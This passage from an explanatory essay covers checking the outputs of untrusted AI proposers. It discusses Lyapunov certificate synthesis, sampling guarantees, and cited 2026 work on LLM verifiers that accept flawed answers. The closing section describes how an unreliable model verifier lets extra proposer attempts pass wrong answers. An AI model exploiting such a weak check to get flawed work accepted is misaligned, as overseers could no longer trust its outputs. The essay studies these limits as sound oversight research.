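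An earlier sampling method does guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the system is always safe. It requires knowing how quickly the functions involved can change, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. For a two-variable electric motor, it needed 257,149 samples to reach 99% confidence. For a system with four variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would have guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

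### What do other tasks for AI lack?

Certificate synthesis works with an untrusted proposer because Lyapunov's theorem specifies exactly which inequalities prove stability, the equations define what the system does, and a program can check the inequalities without human judgement. Formal mathematics has close equivalents of these conditions, since a proof assistant fixes the rules and the statement to be proved. Software with a precise specification has them too.

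The equations are the easiest of the three to do without. Abate notes that the SMT check requires full knowledge of the model, and presents sampling as a way to avoid both this requirement and the solver's limits on size. If the equations are known only approximately, a bound on their error can keep the proof valid. The conclusion is weaker in either case, but its meaning is still clear.

A missing proof rule is a more serious problem. No known set of inequalities defines good medical advice or an honest summary, so a checker would have to test something that only resembles the goal. Choosing the right test can be difficult even in pure mathematics. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for functions that decrease as a geometric procedure advances, much as V decreases along a trajectory. Adjusting the scoring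 until it matched the intended goal took the most time. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) notes that any proposer is acceptable once the checker is correct, but leaves mathematicians to ensure that the score reflects the mathematics they care about.

Without a mechanical check, the verifier has to be a person or another model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses the verification for training or assumes that the verifier checks correctly. Earlier guarantees from the same authors assumed an ideal human verifier, who confirms valid answers and finds errors before tiring.

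A language model used as a verifier doesn't automatically meet that standard. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), it can reject good arguments and accept flawed ones when a question is near the limit of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the answers it accepted were hardly more likely to be correct than those it rejected. Such a verifier's soundness error is unknown and varies between questions, so giving the proposer more attempts can make the accepted answers less reliable.
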